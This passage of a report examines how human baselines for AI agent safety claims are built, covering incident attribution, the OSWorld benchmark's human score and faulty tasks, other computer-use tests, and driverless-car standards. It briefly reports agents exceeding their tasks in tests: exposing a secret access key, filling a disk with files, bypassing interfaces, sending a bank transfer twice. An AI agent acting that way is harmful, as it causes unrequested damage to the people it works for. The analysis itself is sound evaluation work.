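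Forlini points out that responsibility is still hard to assign, because an AI tool might have exaggerated a flaw or recommended too many changes at once. Investigators could check this by comparing records of the tool's warnings and recommendations with what the engineers installed. Without those records, classifying these outages as AI errors would be as premature as Amazon's dismissal of Kiro's role.

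In the invented comparison, this mistake would also count twice. If a reviewer wrongly attributed five of the 20 human incidents to AI, the agents and the engineers would have 15 each. The ratio of agent to human incidents would rise from 0.5 to 1, and an agent with half the human incident rate would appear no safer than people.

### The same document under different labels

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment involving the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that tested whether a document's stated author changes how managers check it and whom they hold responsible. Managers in finance and human resources were given the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. One group was told that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents themselves. A second group was told that the author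 was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" whom they supervised, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee.

Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the labels had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Differences appeared among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. The figures below combine the average for the "AI tool" label with the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label in that group.

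| Managers at companies with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (1 is perfect) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Requested another review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Accuracy here combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their flags that were correct. The "human employee" label did not produce a similar decline, so the results don't simply reflect how managers treat a subordinate's work.

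BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the author was an AI employee, but does not mention that the effects applied only to some managers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the results as general. The subgroup was probably small. About 23 per cent of managers in the initial survey worked at such companies, and the same share of the final sample would be only about 60 managers per label. The result is plausible but needs repeating with more managers from such companies.

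If this finding holds up, the "AI employee" label could affect both how many of an agent's errors reviewers record and whom they blame. Suppose a human and an AI agent each make 100 errors in similar documents, and reviewers find 50 of the human's but only 42 of the agent's because they check an "AI employee" less carefully. The agent would appear to make 16 per cent fewer errors. Reviewers might also assign more of the blame for those 42 errors to the AI, so the two effects could partly cancel out. A company could avoid both by hiding the author's identity from the people who count the errors.

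## The human score on the OSWorld computer-use test

Many tests of AI agents that operate a computer use a script to check the finished work, so no reviewer has to decide who was to blame. One of the best known is OSWorld, a set of 369 everyday tasks on Ubuntu, such as copying a sheet in a spreadsheet or deleting Amazon's cookies from a browser. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OSWorld* that people completed 72.36 per cent of the tasks and the best agent 12.24 per cent. Agents have since passed the human score, but researchers still use it as the baseline.

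Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset. Files and programs are often already open when the task starts. When the person or agent finishes, the script compares the state of the machine with the expected result. For the cookie task, it checks the browser's cookie data for entries from Amazon. Thirty tasks ask for things the software cannot do, and an agent passes these by declaring them infeasible.

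If the final state doesn't match the expected one, the script attributes the failure to whoever was using the computer. It has no code for a wrong answer key, an unclear instruction or a website that has changed since the task was written.

### Who took the test

The human testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks before or used the programs, which included the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Xie and colleagues recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. In describing the human test, they don't mention a time limit or whether the students could look things up. Agents had at most 15 steps and 30 minutes per task.

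The median task took the students just under two minutes, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI, a research group that later reviewed the test, expects that many of the longest times came from students learning unfamiliar programs.

The published percentages fit one scored result per task, with 267 passes and 102 failures. The counts below follow from those percentages.

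| Tasks | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations (LibreOffice Impress) | 38 of 47 | 81% |
| Spreadsheets (LibreOffice Calc) | 29 of 47 | 62% |
| Email (Thunderbird) | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Took up to one minute | 90 of 106 | 85% |
| Took one to three minutes | 120 of 148 | 81% |
| Took more than three minutes | 57 of 115 | 50% |

Tasks that took more than three minutes account for 58 of the 102 failures. These tasks may have been harder, but they may also have taken longer partly because students got stuck.

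Nobody has published a breakdown of why the students failed. Epoch AI, noting that the original study does not analyse this, assumes a mix of ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and low motivation. The human score therefore doesn't separate students who couldn't find the right menu from students whose correct answers the grading script rejected.

A score from newcomers is a reasonable baseline for judging whether an agent can do what an ordinary user could work out. It is a poor baseline for a company that wants to replace an experienced bookkeeper, because the bookkeeper would probably pass more than 62 per cent of the spreadsheet tasks.

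### Faulty tasks counted as human error

For Epoch AI's review, one author inspected every task and the other checked a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10 per cent of tasks. In one task, the stored answer for a median price is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the instruction is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires both times to be set to noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Some scripts are too lenient. When a user asks to zoom out "a little bit", the script accepts any reduction, even to an impractical 10 per cent.

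Many other instructions are ambiguous. "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and Epoch AI's researchers disagreed about whether that task was fair. They noticed that people more familiar with making slides, images or code were less likely to find such instructions hopelessly unclear. Students who were new to the software may therefore have lost more marks to ambiguity than experienced users would have.

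If 10 per cent of the tasks were invalid and the students failed every one, they passed 267 of the other 332, or 80 per cent. But lenient scripts may also have passed bad work, and if the students passed every invalid task, they passed only 69 per cent of the valid ones.

| Invalid tasks | Score on valid tasks if people failed all invalid ones | Score on valid tasks if people passed all invalid ones |
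|---|---|---|
| 10% (37 tasks) | 80% | 69% |
| 20% (74 tasks) | 91% | 65% |

The 20 per cent in the table is invented, but the true figure for the students could well exceed 10 per cent. They took an earlier version of the test, which probably had more faults than the one Epoch AI examined after a major repair. The earlier version had been partly checked, since Xie and colleagues fixed some faulty tasks during their own experiments.

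Epoch AI also reasons that ambiguity affects no more than 28 per cent of tasks, because students passed the other 72 per cent. This doesn't follow, since a student can pass an ambiguous task by guessing the intended meaning. The 28 per cent is an upper limit only on the share of tasks that students failed because of ambiguity.

### A repaired test with an old human score

OSWorld's makers released the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, they changed most of the instructions and scripts, and have since changed more than 10 per cent of the instructions again. The project's web page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers among those who gave feedback or helped with the repairs. These companies had more reason to report tasks in which their agents lost marks for correct work than tasks in which bad work passed.

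XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, reran AI systems on the repaired test and asked users to compare their results with the new scores. On its page, the lab still lists a human score of 72.36 per cent and mentions no new test of people, so the human score on the repaired version appears to be unknown.

Retesting only the agents after a test is repaired can make them look better than people when the two are equally good. Suppose people and an agent can each do 85 per cent of the valid tasks, but 15 of 100 tasks are broken and nobody can pass them. Both score about 72 per cent. If the makers then repair the 15 tasks and retest only the agent, its score rises to 85 per cent while the human score stays at 72. The agent now appears to fail about half as often as people.

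*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that leading agents had scored above 85 per cent on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, surpassing the human baseline of 72.36 per cent.

Some of that lead is probably real. If 10 per cent of the repaired tasks were still invalid, an agent that scored 85 per cent passed between 83 and 94 per cent of the valid tasks. The lower figure is still slightly above the 80 per cent that the first row of the table gives as the students' maximum. But if 20 per cent of the original tasks were invalid, the students could have passed as many as 91 per cent of the valid ones, and the agent might have no lead.

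Other changes could lower the agents' scores. About 10 per cent of tasks depend on live websites, and a task can become impossible when a site changes. One script that checks a hotel search relies on the exact structure of a TripAdvisor page.

Giving people and agents the same faulty test would be better, but tasks that are broken for both would still make the relative gap between them look smaller than it is. When a blind panel compares two groups of clinicians, the errors it wrongly counts have the same effect.

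### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

Agents do much worse on *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while a new email changes the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6 per cent of the tasks, although it had scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified. Developers have released newer models since.

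The scoring rule explains part of the drop. According to Epoch AI, each task has about 27 checkpoints and counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 per cent when unfinished tasks received partial credit. People would also lose marks under the all-or-nothing rule. Someone with a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about 58 per cent of tasks (0.98²⁷), if the errors were independent.

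*OSWorld 2.0* mainly compares agents with people on time, not success. Two annotators completed each task during quality checks, and the team revised or removed tasks found to be infeasible or ambiguous. These checks are a good way to find faulty tasks, but they can't provide a human success rate because the team kept only tasks that people could do. Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes had the opposite problem, since human drivers had failed in every crash.

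### Whether human mistakes set a ceiling for AI

In *UI-CUBE* (2025), Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues at UiPath, which sells automation software, tested people who had never used the programs in the benchmark. These participants scored 97.9 per cent on simple tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, but 61.2 per cent on complex ones. The best agent scored 19.4 per cent on the complex tasks. *UI-CUBE* described the human score of 61.2 per cent as "a realistic ceiling for current AI systems" in unfamiliar business software.

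The reasons Cristescu and colleagues give for the human failures do not support treating the score as a ceiling. Some tasks required testers to type their answers in JSON, a data format in which a missing comma can make the whole answer invalid, so someone who had collected all the right figures could still fail. Language models write JSON routinely. Other failures came from long sequences in which one slip invalidated everything, and from programs the testers had to learn as they went. They also cite another test of business software, WorkArena++, on which people scored 93.9 per cent after minimal training. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that a little practice can help a lot.

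The 61.2 per cent figure for complex tasks also depends on how the results are grouped. It matches the unweighted average of seven groups of tasks, including a project-planning board on which people passed every task. The published breakdown lists that board among the simple tasks, and without it the average falls to 54.7 per cent.

Agents have since beaten people on some similar tests. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gave 300 tasks to AI models and to people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks.

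| Platform | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% |

The Linux result is better evidence than the OSWorld comparison that agents can outperform newcomers, because the agents and people did the same tasks under the same scripts. Shen and colleagues had also checked that the scripts would accept a correct solution, and had tested them on failed attempts. People still failed about a quarter of the Linux tasks, a similar share to OSWorld. This suggests that faulty scripts don't explain most of the students' failures on OSWorld, though the OS-Omni tasks are longer.

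A test can also leave out failures caused by its own equipment, such as a crashed virtual machine or a lost connection. XLANG Lab allows a limited version of this on OSWorld. Developers can skip eight Google Drive tasks, which may not start properly, and report results on the other 361. The human score includes all eight, but leaving them out would change it little, to between 71.7 and 74.0 per cent.

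A broader exclusion could matter more if testers applied it only to agents. Suppose a person and an agent each pass 76 of 100 tasks, and equipment faults cause five of each one's failures. If the testers drop only the agent's five, its score rises to 76 out of 95, or 80 per cent, while the person's stays at 76 per cent.

### Human tests with missing details

Xie and colleagues said more about their human testers than many researchers do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports introducing tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. One report stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that these omissions do not show that the human tests were badly run.

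Their own experiment shows that human scores depend on how a test is given. They gave 960 questions from ten such tests to 153 people and varied how long people saw each image and whether they read the question first. Across the main set of questions, people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9 per cent right, while people who read the question first and took as long as they liked got 81.0 per cent right. On one of the ten tests, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points.

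Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those who read the question first and had unlimited time. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons. A developer could therefore compare its model with whichever group made it look better, and readers of most of the 49 reports could not tell.

People can score poorly even with unlimited time. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95 per cent. Kang and colleagues measured at most 60.6 per cent on a sample of its questions, even though they had reduced the choices to two. Their participants viewed the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. If a model received the images at full resolution, beating that lower score would be weak evidence of its reasoning ability. Researchers have proposed reporting checklists for human baselines to prevent this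 kind of confusion.

### Failing a task and causing harm

A success score counts all failures the same, whether or not they cause harm. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) sorts them by type. A "critical mistake" misses the main goal, and a "misunderstanding" follows a plausible but wrong reading of the instruction without causing outside harm. A "bad side effect" achieves the goal but also causes harm, risk or some other unwanted result.

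Lù and colleagues applied the scheme to recordings of people using computers. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The team then swapped the instructions, which produced 850 mismatches between the instruction and what the person had done, and classed 232 of them as bad side effects. This count doesn't give a human error rate, because the annotators had followed their original instructions, but researchers could use the same categories for real mistakes by people and agents.

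Side effects are easy to miss because the requested work looks finished. In one recording, the person published text that the swapped instruction had not asked for, and Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, marked the task as successful. On the harder recordings, the best AI judge averaged 80.9 per cent accuracy across matching and mismatched pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Agents have caused side effects in tests too. *OSWorld 2.0* added checks for them to some of its tasks and found that one agent uploaded a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another agent filled a computer's remaining disk space with audio files. In about a third of 216 runs by two leading models, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading data directly from the browser. This isn't always harmful, but the agent can miss warnings that a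 program would show a person.

In OS-Omni, an agent sent the same bank transfer twice. A pass-or-fail script would score that agent zero, the same as one that never opened the banking app, although only the duplicate transfer would cost a real customer money.

An agent can therefore have a higher success score than people and still do more harm. The figures below are invented.

| Result per 100 tasks | People | Agent |
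|---|---|---|
| Passed without harm | 74 | 84 |
| Passed but caused harm | 1 | 6 |
| Failed without harm | 24 | 6 |
| Failed and caused harm | 1 | 4 |
| Success score | 75% | 90% |
| Tasks with harm | 2% | 10% |

A company could truthfully say that this agent fails less than half as often as people, even though it causes harm five times as often. The human score of 72.36 per cent on OSWorld cannot show whether real agents follow this pattern, because Xie and colleagues recorded only the students' times and whether their results were correct. A new human test would also have to check for side effects and give people a reason to be careful, since a student loses nothing by deleting the wrong file on a virtual machine that testers will soon reset.

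## How to build a human baseline for an agent safety claim

Companies and commentators have mostly taken their human figures from people who collected them for another purpose. The table shows who produced the figure in each of the seven cases, and how.

| Case | Who coded the events | Knew the outcome? | One rule for people and AI? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes (94 per cent) | NHTSA researchers | Yes | No AI in the data | None, a share of crashes |
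| Aviation accidents | Investigators, then researchers | Yes | No AI in the data | None, a share of accidents |
| Hospital deaths | Physicians reading charts | Yes | No AI in the data | Deaths or admissions |
| Waymo | Police for people, the company for its cars | Yes | Same for blame, different for reporting | Miles driven |
| Uber in Tempe | NTSB | Yes | No, three rules give three answers | None, a single death |
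| Amazon and Kiro | Amazon | Yes | No comparison published | Unpublished number of changes |
| OSWorld | A script | It checks nothing else | At first, but only agents retook the repaired test | 369 tasks |

Only Waymo and OSWorld have results for both people and AI over a known amount of activity. The first Nairobi trial did better than any case in the table because its physicians did not know which clinicians had the AI tool or what happened to the patients. The researchers could withhold this information because they planned both measurements together.

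A company that wants to claim its agent is safer than people should do the same, and make the main decisions before seeing any results. The example below is a coding agent that changes live computer systems, but the steps apply to other agents too.

### From the claim to the count

The company should first write down its exact claim. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations for comparing cars that have an automated driving system (ADS) with human drivers. It considers the question "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" too broad. A better question specifies the kind of crash, the drivers and the area. For the coding agent, the claim might be that from January to June, version 3 caused fewer outages of at least five minutes per 1,000 changes than the company's on-call engineers did. Writing this down first prevents the company from switching to a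 different kind of outage if the results disappoint.

AI researchers often leave such details open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and advises test makers to define precisely what they are measuring, including what they leave out. Only 32.4 per cent of the reports compared models with a human baseline, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

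Next, the company should define harm by results that anyone can observe, such as customers losing service for five minutes or staff having to restore data from a backup. Reviewers should list every event with such a result before they discuss its cause. If they discussed causes first, they might file a deletion under "access controls" and never add it to the agent's incidents.

Observable results can still be misleading if the company looks harder for them in the agent's work than in people's work, or the reverse. An alarm that monitors only the agent's changes will find more of the agent's outages. Outage counts also leave out mistakes that somebody caught in time, so the company could separately count changes that staff had to reverse within an hour. It should not assume that an agent with fewer small incidents will also have fewer serious ones. Scanlon and colleagues warn against this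 assumption for cars, because minor and severe crashes can have different causes.

The company should then count involvement, meaning every listed event that followed a change by the agent or an engineer, whoever was to blame. This avoids most arguments about responsibility, but it also includes events that would have happened anyway. Suppose that for every 10,000 changes, engineers cause four outages and the agent causes two, while unrelated hardware failures follow another six changes on each side. The involvement rates are 10 and 8, so the agent appears only 20 per cent better even though it causes half as many outages. A separate count of fault can reveal this difference. Reviewers should make that count without knowing who made each change, and the company should publish both counts.

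Differences in the mix of work can distort the comparison even more. Suppose engineers and the agent both have one incident per 10,000 routine changes and 20 per 10,000 database migrations. Migrations make up a fifth of the engineers' changes but only a twentieth of the agent's. The engineers' overall rate is then 4.8 per 10,000 and the agent's is 1.95, which is 59 per cent lower even though the two are equally reliable on each kind of change. The company could compare each kind of change separately or, better, randomly assign suitable tasks to the agent or an engineer, much as Penda randomly assigned its AI tool to clinicians.

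The engineers and the agent also need to have the same permissions and safeguards. If a colleague reviews every change an engineer makes but nobody reviews the agent's changes, the comparison measures the effect of review as well as the agent's reliability. A company that plans to run the agent without review can still make this comparison, but it should state that it is comparing reviewed engineers with an unreviewed agent.

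### Three categories of work

The company should record three kinds of work, each with its own number of changes and incidents:

- human work, in which no agent took part
- agent work, in which nobody approved or supervised the agent's individual actions
- joint work, in which a person approved, edited or supervised what the agent did

The team building the baseline should assign each task to a category, such as "human" or "joint", when the work starts. If the team waits until something has gone wrong, a manager may classify an incident as "human" because the supervisor was careless, and the agent's record will improve whenever its supervisors do badly. If an engineer approves 47 of the agent's steps without reading them, the task still counts as joint work.

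If nearly everyone at a company uses an agent, the human category may become very small. The remaining changes could be unusual, such as emergency repairs or jobs engineers consider too delicate for the agent. The company would then have to assign some ordinary tasks to people working without the agent, or use data from before it introduced the agent and accept that its systems have changed since.

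A human baseline also needs logs that would let somebody else repeat the classification of errors. For each change, the logs should show which account and program acted, what the person requested, what permissions applied, who approved the action and which version of the agent was running. The company should keep similar records for its engineers. If reviewers have every command the agent issued but only an engineer's recollection of a night shift, they can't apply the same test to both.

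### Which people to compare with

The average person is a fair baseline for a claim about total harm if the AI system would replace a typical mix of people. If robotaxis replaced a random sample of car trips, they would replace drunk and tired drivers in proportion to their share of trips, so the average crash rate would be appropriate. It would be less appropriate if they mainly replaced professional taxi drivers. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide differences in driver experience, driver impairment and driving conditions.

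For a claim about replacing particular workers, the fair comparison is with the people who do that job, working their usual hours with their usual tools and colleagues. For a coding agent, computer science students who have never used the software would set too low a standard. The company's best engineer, working on one task with unlimited time, would set a higher standard than the company meets today.

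British and United Nations rules for driverless cars use a third comparator, the "careful and competent" driver. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a page on research for the British government, says this standard is already a legal benchmark for assessing human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as such drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall.

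The government's draft, published in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than average, because average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. The draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically meaningful results soon, crash risk varies by type of road, and some police forces have had problems collecting data. Crash figures would also arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

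Officials would instead assess how a vehicle behaves, including how it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and interacts with other road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

This is a sensible test for permission to drive, since a regulator has to decide before a vehicle has much of a crash record. But it doesn't produce a human error rate, so a manufacturer that passes has shown that its car drives in an approved way but can't say from this test alone how much less often it will crash than people do.

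The draft sets conditions for companies that use human data to show that a vehicle is safe. The data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules. As with Waymo's attentive drivers, nobody knows how far such people drive. Suppose a region has 1,000 crashes over 1,000 million miles, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 300 of the crashes and 100 million of the miles. The other drivers have 700 crashes over 900 million miles, or 0.78 per million. An analyst who can exclude the 300 crashes but not the 100 million miles would divide 700 by 1,000 million and get 0.70 per million, which would make the automated car look worse than it should.

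The analyst also depends on police officers to decide who was distracted, usually after a crash. If officers tend to assume that a driver who crashed was inattentive, the analyst will exclude too many crashes from the careful group. In the extreme case, an analyst who defined careful drivers as those who make no mistakes would find that careful drivers never cause a crash.

Before their joint report in 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent driver, safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver "who does not cause a fault accident". Blame would have mattered even more under the third standard, because someone would have had to rule on fault before anyone could tell whether a vehicle had met it. Respondents disagreed about which standard to use, and some thought all three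 were too low. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

The UN regulation uses nearly the same words. An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as one driven by a "competent and careful" person. A UN forum approved the regulation in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave an expected start date about a month later, but the United Nations' treaty notice (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027, and it will take effect then unless more than a fifth of them object. The British principles are still a draft. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final version will go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers'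 association.

Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in how they interpret the UN standard. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they must explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, but they may compare a car with a model of a driver, assess its behaviour, or combine methods. The draft does not presume any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore both claim to match such a driver while using different human baselines. UN officials expect to consider the guidance for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

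The regulation also requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data and manufacturers to monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road. This will improve the evidence about automated cars, but companies will still have to get much of their data on human drivers from police files and insurance claims.

### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that comparing AI with people working alone is often the wrong approach, because it encourages developers to build systems that replace people. They want researchers to measure how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. They note that a more accurate system is not always a better partner, because people may find its mistakes harder to predict.

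Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Cheap tests of the AI alone would screen for basic abilities, and tests with simulated users would help developers improve how it works with people. Tests with real people would follow when a system is close to deployment. They would keep tests of the AI alone, which they agree are needed for automated driving.

Joint measurement has an advantage that Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss. Nobody has to decide whether an incident was "user error", because every incident during joint work counts against the combination of person and AI. The deletion Kiro carried out, for example, would count against Kiro and the engineer running it together.

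As with supervised cars, however, the combined rate can't show what would happen if the company removed the person. Nor can analysts reliably calculate it from separate tests of the person and the AI. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes such a calculation for an AI assistant that looks for hazards in a laboratory. If a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and the assistant spots 70 per cent, both miss a hazard 6 per cent of the time:

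share missed by both = 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

If a researcher catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant catches 70 per cent, the pair would catch 94 per cent between them. Radpour uses this calculation to criticise the makers of a laboratory safety test, who had judged AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70 per cent of hazards. He is right that an assistant with a mediocre score can still be useful. But the calculation assumes the two make mistakes independently. If the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the pair still catches only 80 per cent.

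People may also pay less attention when they have help. Suppose the researcher relies on the assistant and now spots only 40 per cent of hazards, while a weaker assistant spots 60 per cent. Even if their mistakes are independent, they miss 24 per cent between them (0.60 × 0.40), more than the 20 per cent the researcher missed alone. Radpour acknowledges the danger of over-reliance and considers shared errors the most dangerous case. His calculation also applies only to an assistant that gives warnings, because an agent that can act may create new hazards.

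Tests with real people are the only good way to find out which of these effects is larger, but they are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest simulated users as a partial substitute, though they say current simulations probably underrepresent the fatigue, bias and variety of real users. This is a serious weakness for safety claims, because a simulated supervisor who never gets bored probably wouldn't reproduce lapses like the one in Tempe, where the human supervisor wasn't watching the road.

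### What the reporting checklists require

Researchers have written checklists to make comparisons between AI and people more trustworthy. RAVE, by Scanlon and colleagues, covers studies of automated cars already on the road. Its 15 recommendations came from a working group that included researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but not the quality of the tests themselves.

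The table compares what the two checklists say about matters that affect a human error rate.

| Question | RAVE | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the people? | Recommends descriptive statistics for both groups | Asks for the sample and how researchers recruited it |
| Were conditions the same? | Requires researchers to address reporting differences and match units; recommends addressing exposure differences | Asks for differences between the human and AI tests |
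| Did a person supervise the AI? | Required | No item |
| Did coders agree? | No item | Asks for agreement between human graders |
| Did coders know the outcome, or whose work it was? | No item | No separate item |
| Who decided whose mistake it was, and by what rule? | No item, but requires a description of any added classifications | No item |

RAVE's strongest rule is that researchers should make reasonable choices and, where bias may remain, err towards underestimating the automated system's safety. For attribution, this would mean blaming the agent when the cause of an incident is unclear. Scanlon and colleagues also recommend testing whether the results change under different methods. Both recommendations would improve most agent safety claims, but a company could follow the whole checklist without publishing a rule for deciding who caused an incident. That omission matters less for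 driverless cars, because studies that count every crash a car is in don't need such a rule.

RAVE also recommends reporting incidents per mile instead of miles per incident, because readers easily misjudge miles per incident. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25 per cent if the starting figure is 750,000, but by half if it is 250,000. Tesla reports miles per collision, and its highway figures for FSD work out to 44 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than in manually driven Teslas.

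Under STREAM, developers should also describe the people in a human baseline, how they performed and how testers elicited that performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest.

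Reed and colleagues' own comparison shows how hard it is to add a human baseline afterwards. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. They disclose this difference, which can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent when it had to choose one answer but 44 per cent when it had to select every correct one, although the questions also differed slightly.

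STREAM has no rules for attributing errors. That is reasonable for tests like these, where a wrong answer can come only from the person, the model or a faulty answer key, but it would be a serious omission if developers used the checklist for agents that share accounts and live systems with people.

McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues on how developers may report that a model scored "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the people were. A company could completely fix this problem with the choice of comparator and still blame users for its agent's mistakes.

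For an agent, a company should therefore add three things to either checklist: the rule for deciding who acted, the share of incidents in which reviewers could not tell, and the result when all those incidents count against the agent.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company's agent makes 40,000 changes to live systems in six months and has 12 incidents. Its engineers make another 100,000 changes and have 50 incidents. The company defines an incident as an outage of at least five minutes, and the agent and the engineers do similar work.

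agent rate = 12 ÷ 40,000 = 0.30 per 1,000 changes

human rate = 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.50 per 1,000 changes

ratio = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

The company announces that its agent has 40 per cent fewer incidents than people.

An investigator then compares the incident files with the agent's activity log. In 10 of the 50 incidents attributed to humans, the agent had acted under an engineer's login. The agent's total of 40,000 logged changes already includes the changes behind these incidents, so the investigator has to move the 10 incidents to the agent's count but leave the change totals as they are.

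agent rate = (12 + 10) ÷ 40,000 = 0.55 per 1,000 changes

human rate = (50 − 10) ÷ 100,000 = 0.40 per 1,000 changes

ratio = 0.55 ÷ 0.40 = 1.375, or about 1.38

The agent now has 38 per cent more incidents than people.

The correction would have been smaller if the company had also counted some of the agent's changes as human. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 changes counted as human were made by the agent under engineers' logins. The investigator would move these changes too, giving 22 incidents in 45,000 changes for the agent and 40 in 95,000 for people. The ratio would be 1.16.

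In the original case, the investigator next checks how many incidents went unrecorded. Monitoring data show that the company recorded 95 per cent of the agent's incidents but only 60 per cent of the engineers', because engineers often fixed short outages without reporting them. The investigator therefore adjusts both counts for underreporting.

agent incidents = 22 ÷ 0.95 = 23.2, or 0.58 per 1,000 changes

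human incidents = 40 ÷ 0.60 = 66.7, or 0.67 per 1,000 changes

ratio = 0.579 ÷ 0.667 = 0.87

The agent looks better than people again, but its advantage is 13 per cent instead of 40. This result depends heavily on the estimate that engineers reported 60 per cent of their incidents. If they had reported more than about 69 per cent, the agent would still look worse.

This calculation also assumes that the company recorded 95 per cent of all the agent's incidents, including those under engineers' logins. But the 10 misfiled incidents came from the engineers' files, so the company may have missed such incidents as often as it missed human ones. The investigator would then divide those 10 by 0.60 and only the other 12 by 0.95:

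agent incidents = (12 ÷ 0.95) + (10 ÷ 0.60) = 12.6 + 16.7 = 29.3, or 0.73 per 1,000 changes

ratio = 0.732 ÷ 0.667 = 1.10

| Calculation | Agent rate per 1,000 | Human rate per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After moving 10 incidents | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| Also adjusted for recording, by who acted | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Also adjusted for recording, by whose login | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

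To choose between the last two rows, the investigator has to find out how the company detected incidents under engineers' logins. The better estimate is 95 per cent if an alarm on the agent's software caught them, and 60 per cent if the company relied on engineers to report them. Until then, the company can't say whether its agent is safer than its engineers, even before allowing for chance.

The company could learn more from recording joint work separately than from any of these ratios. Suppose the agent made 8,000 of its 40,000 changes under engineers' logins, and engineers approved all 8,000. The recorded incidents then divide as follows.

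| Kind of work | Changes | Recorded incidents | Per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100,000 | 40 | 0.40 |
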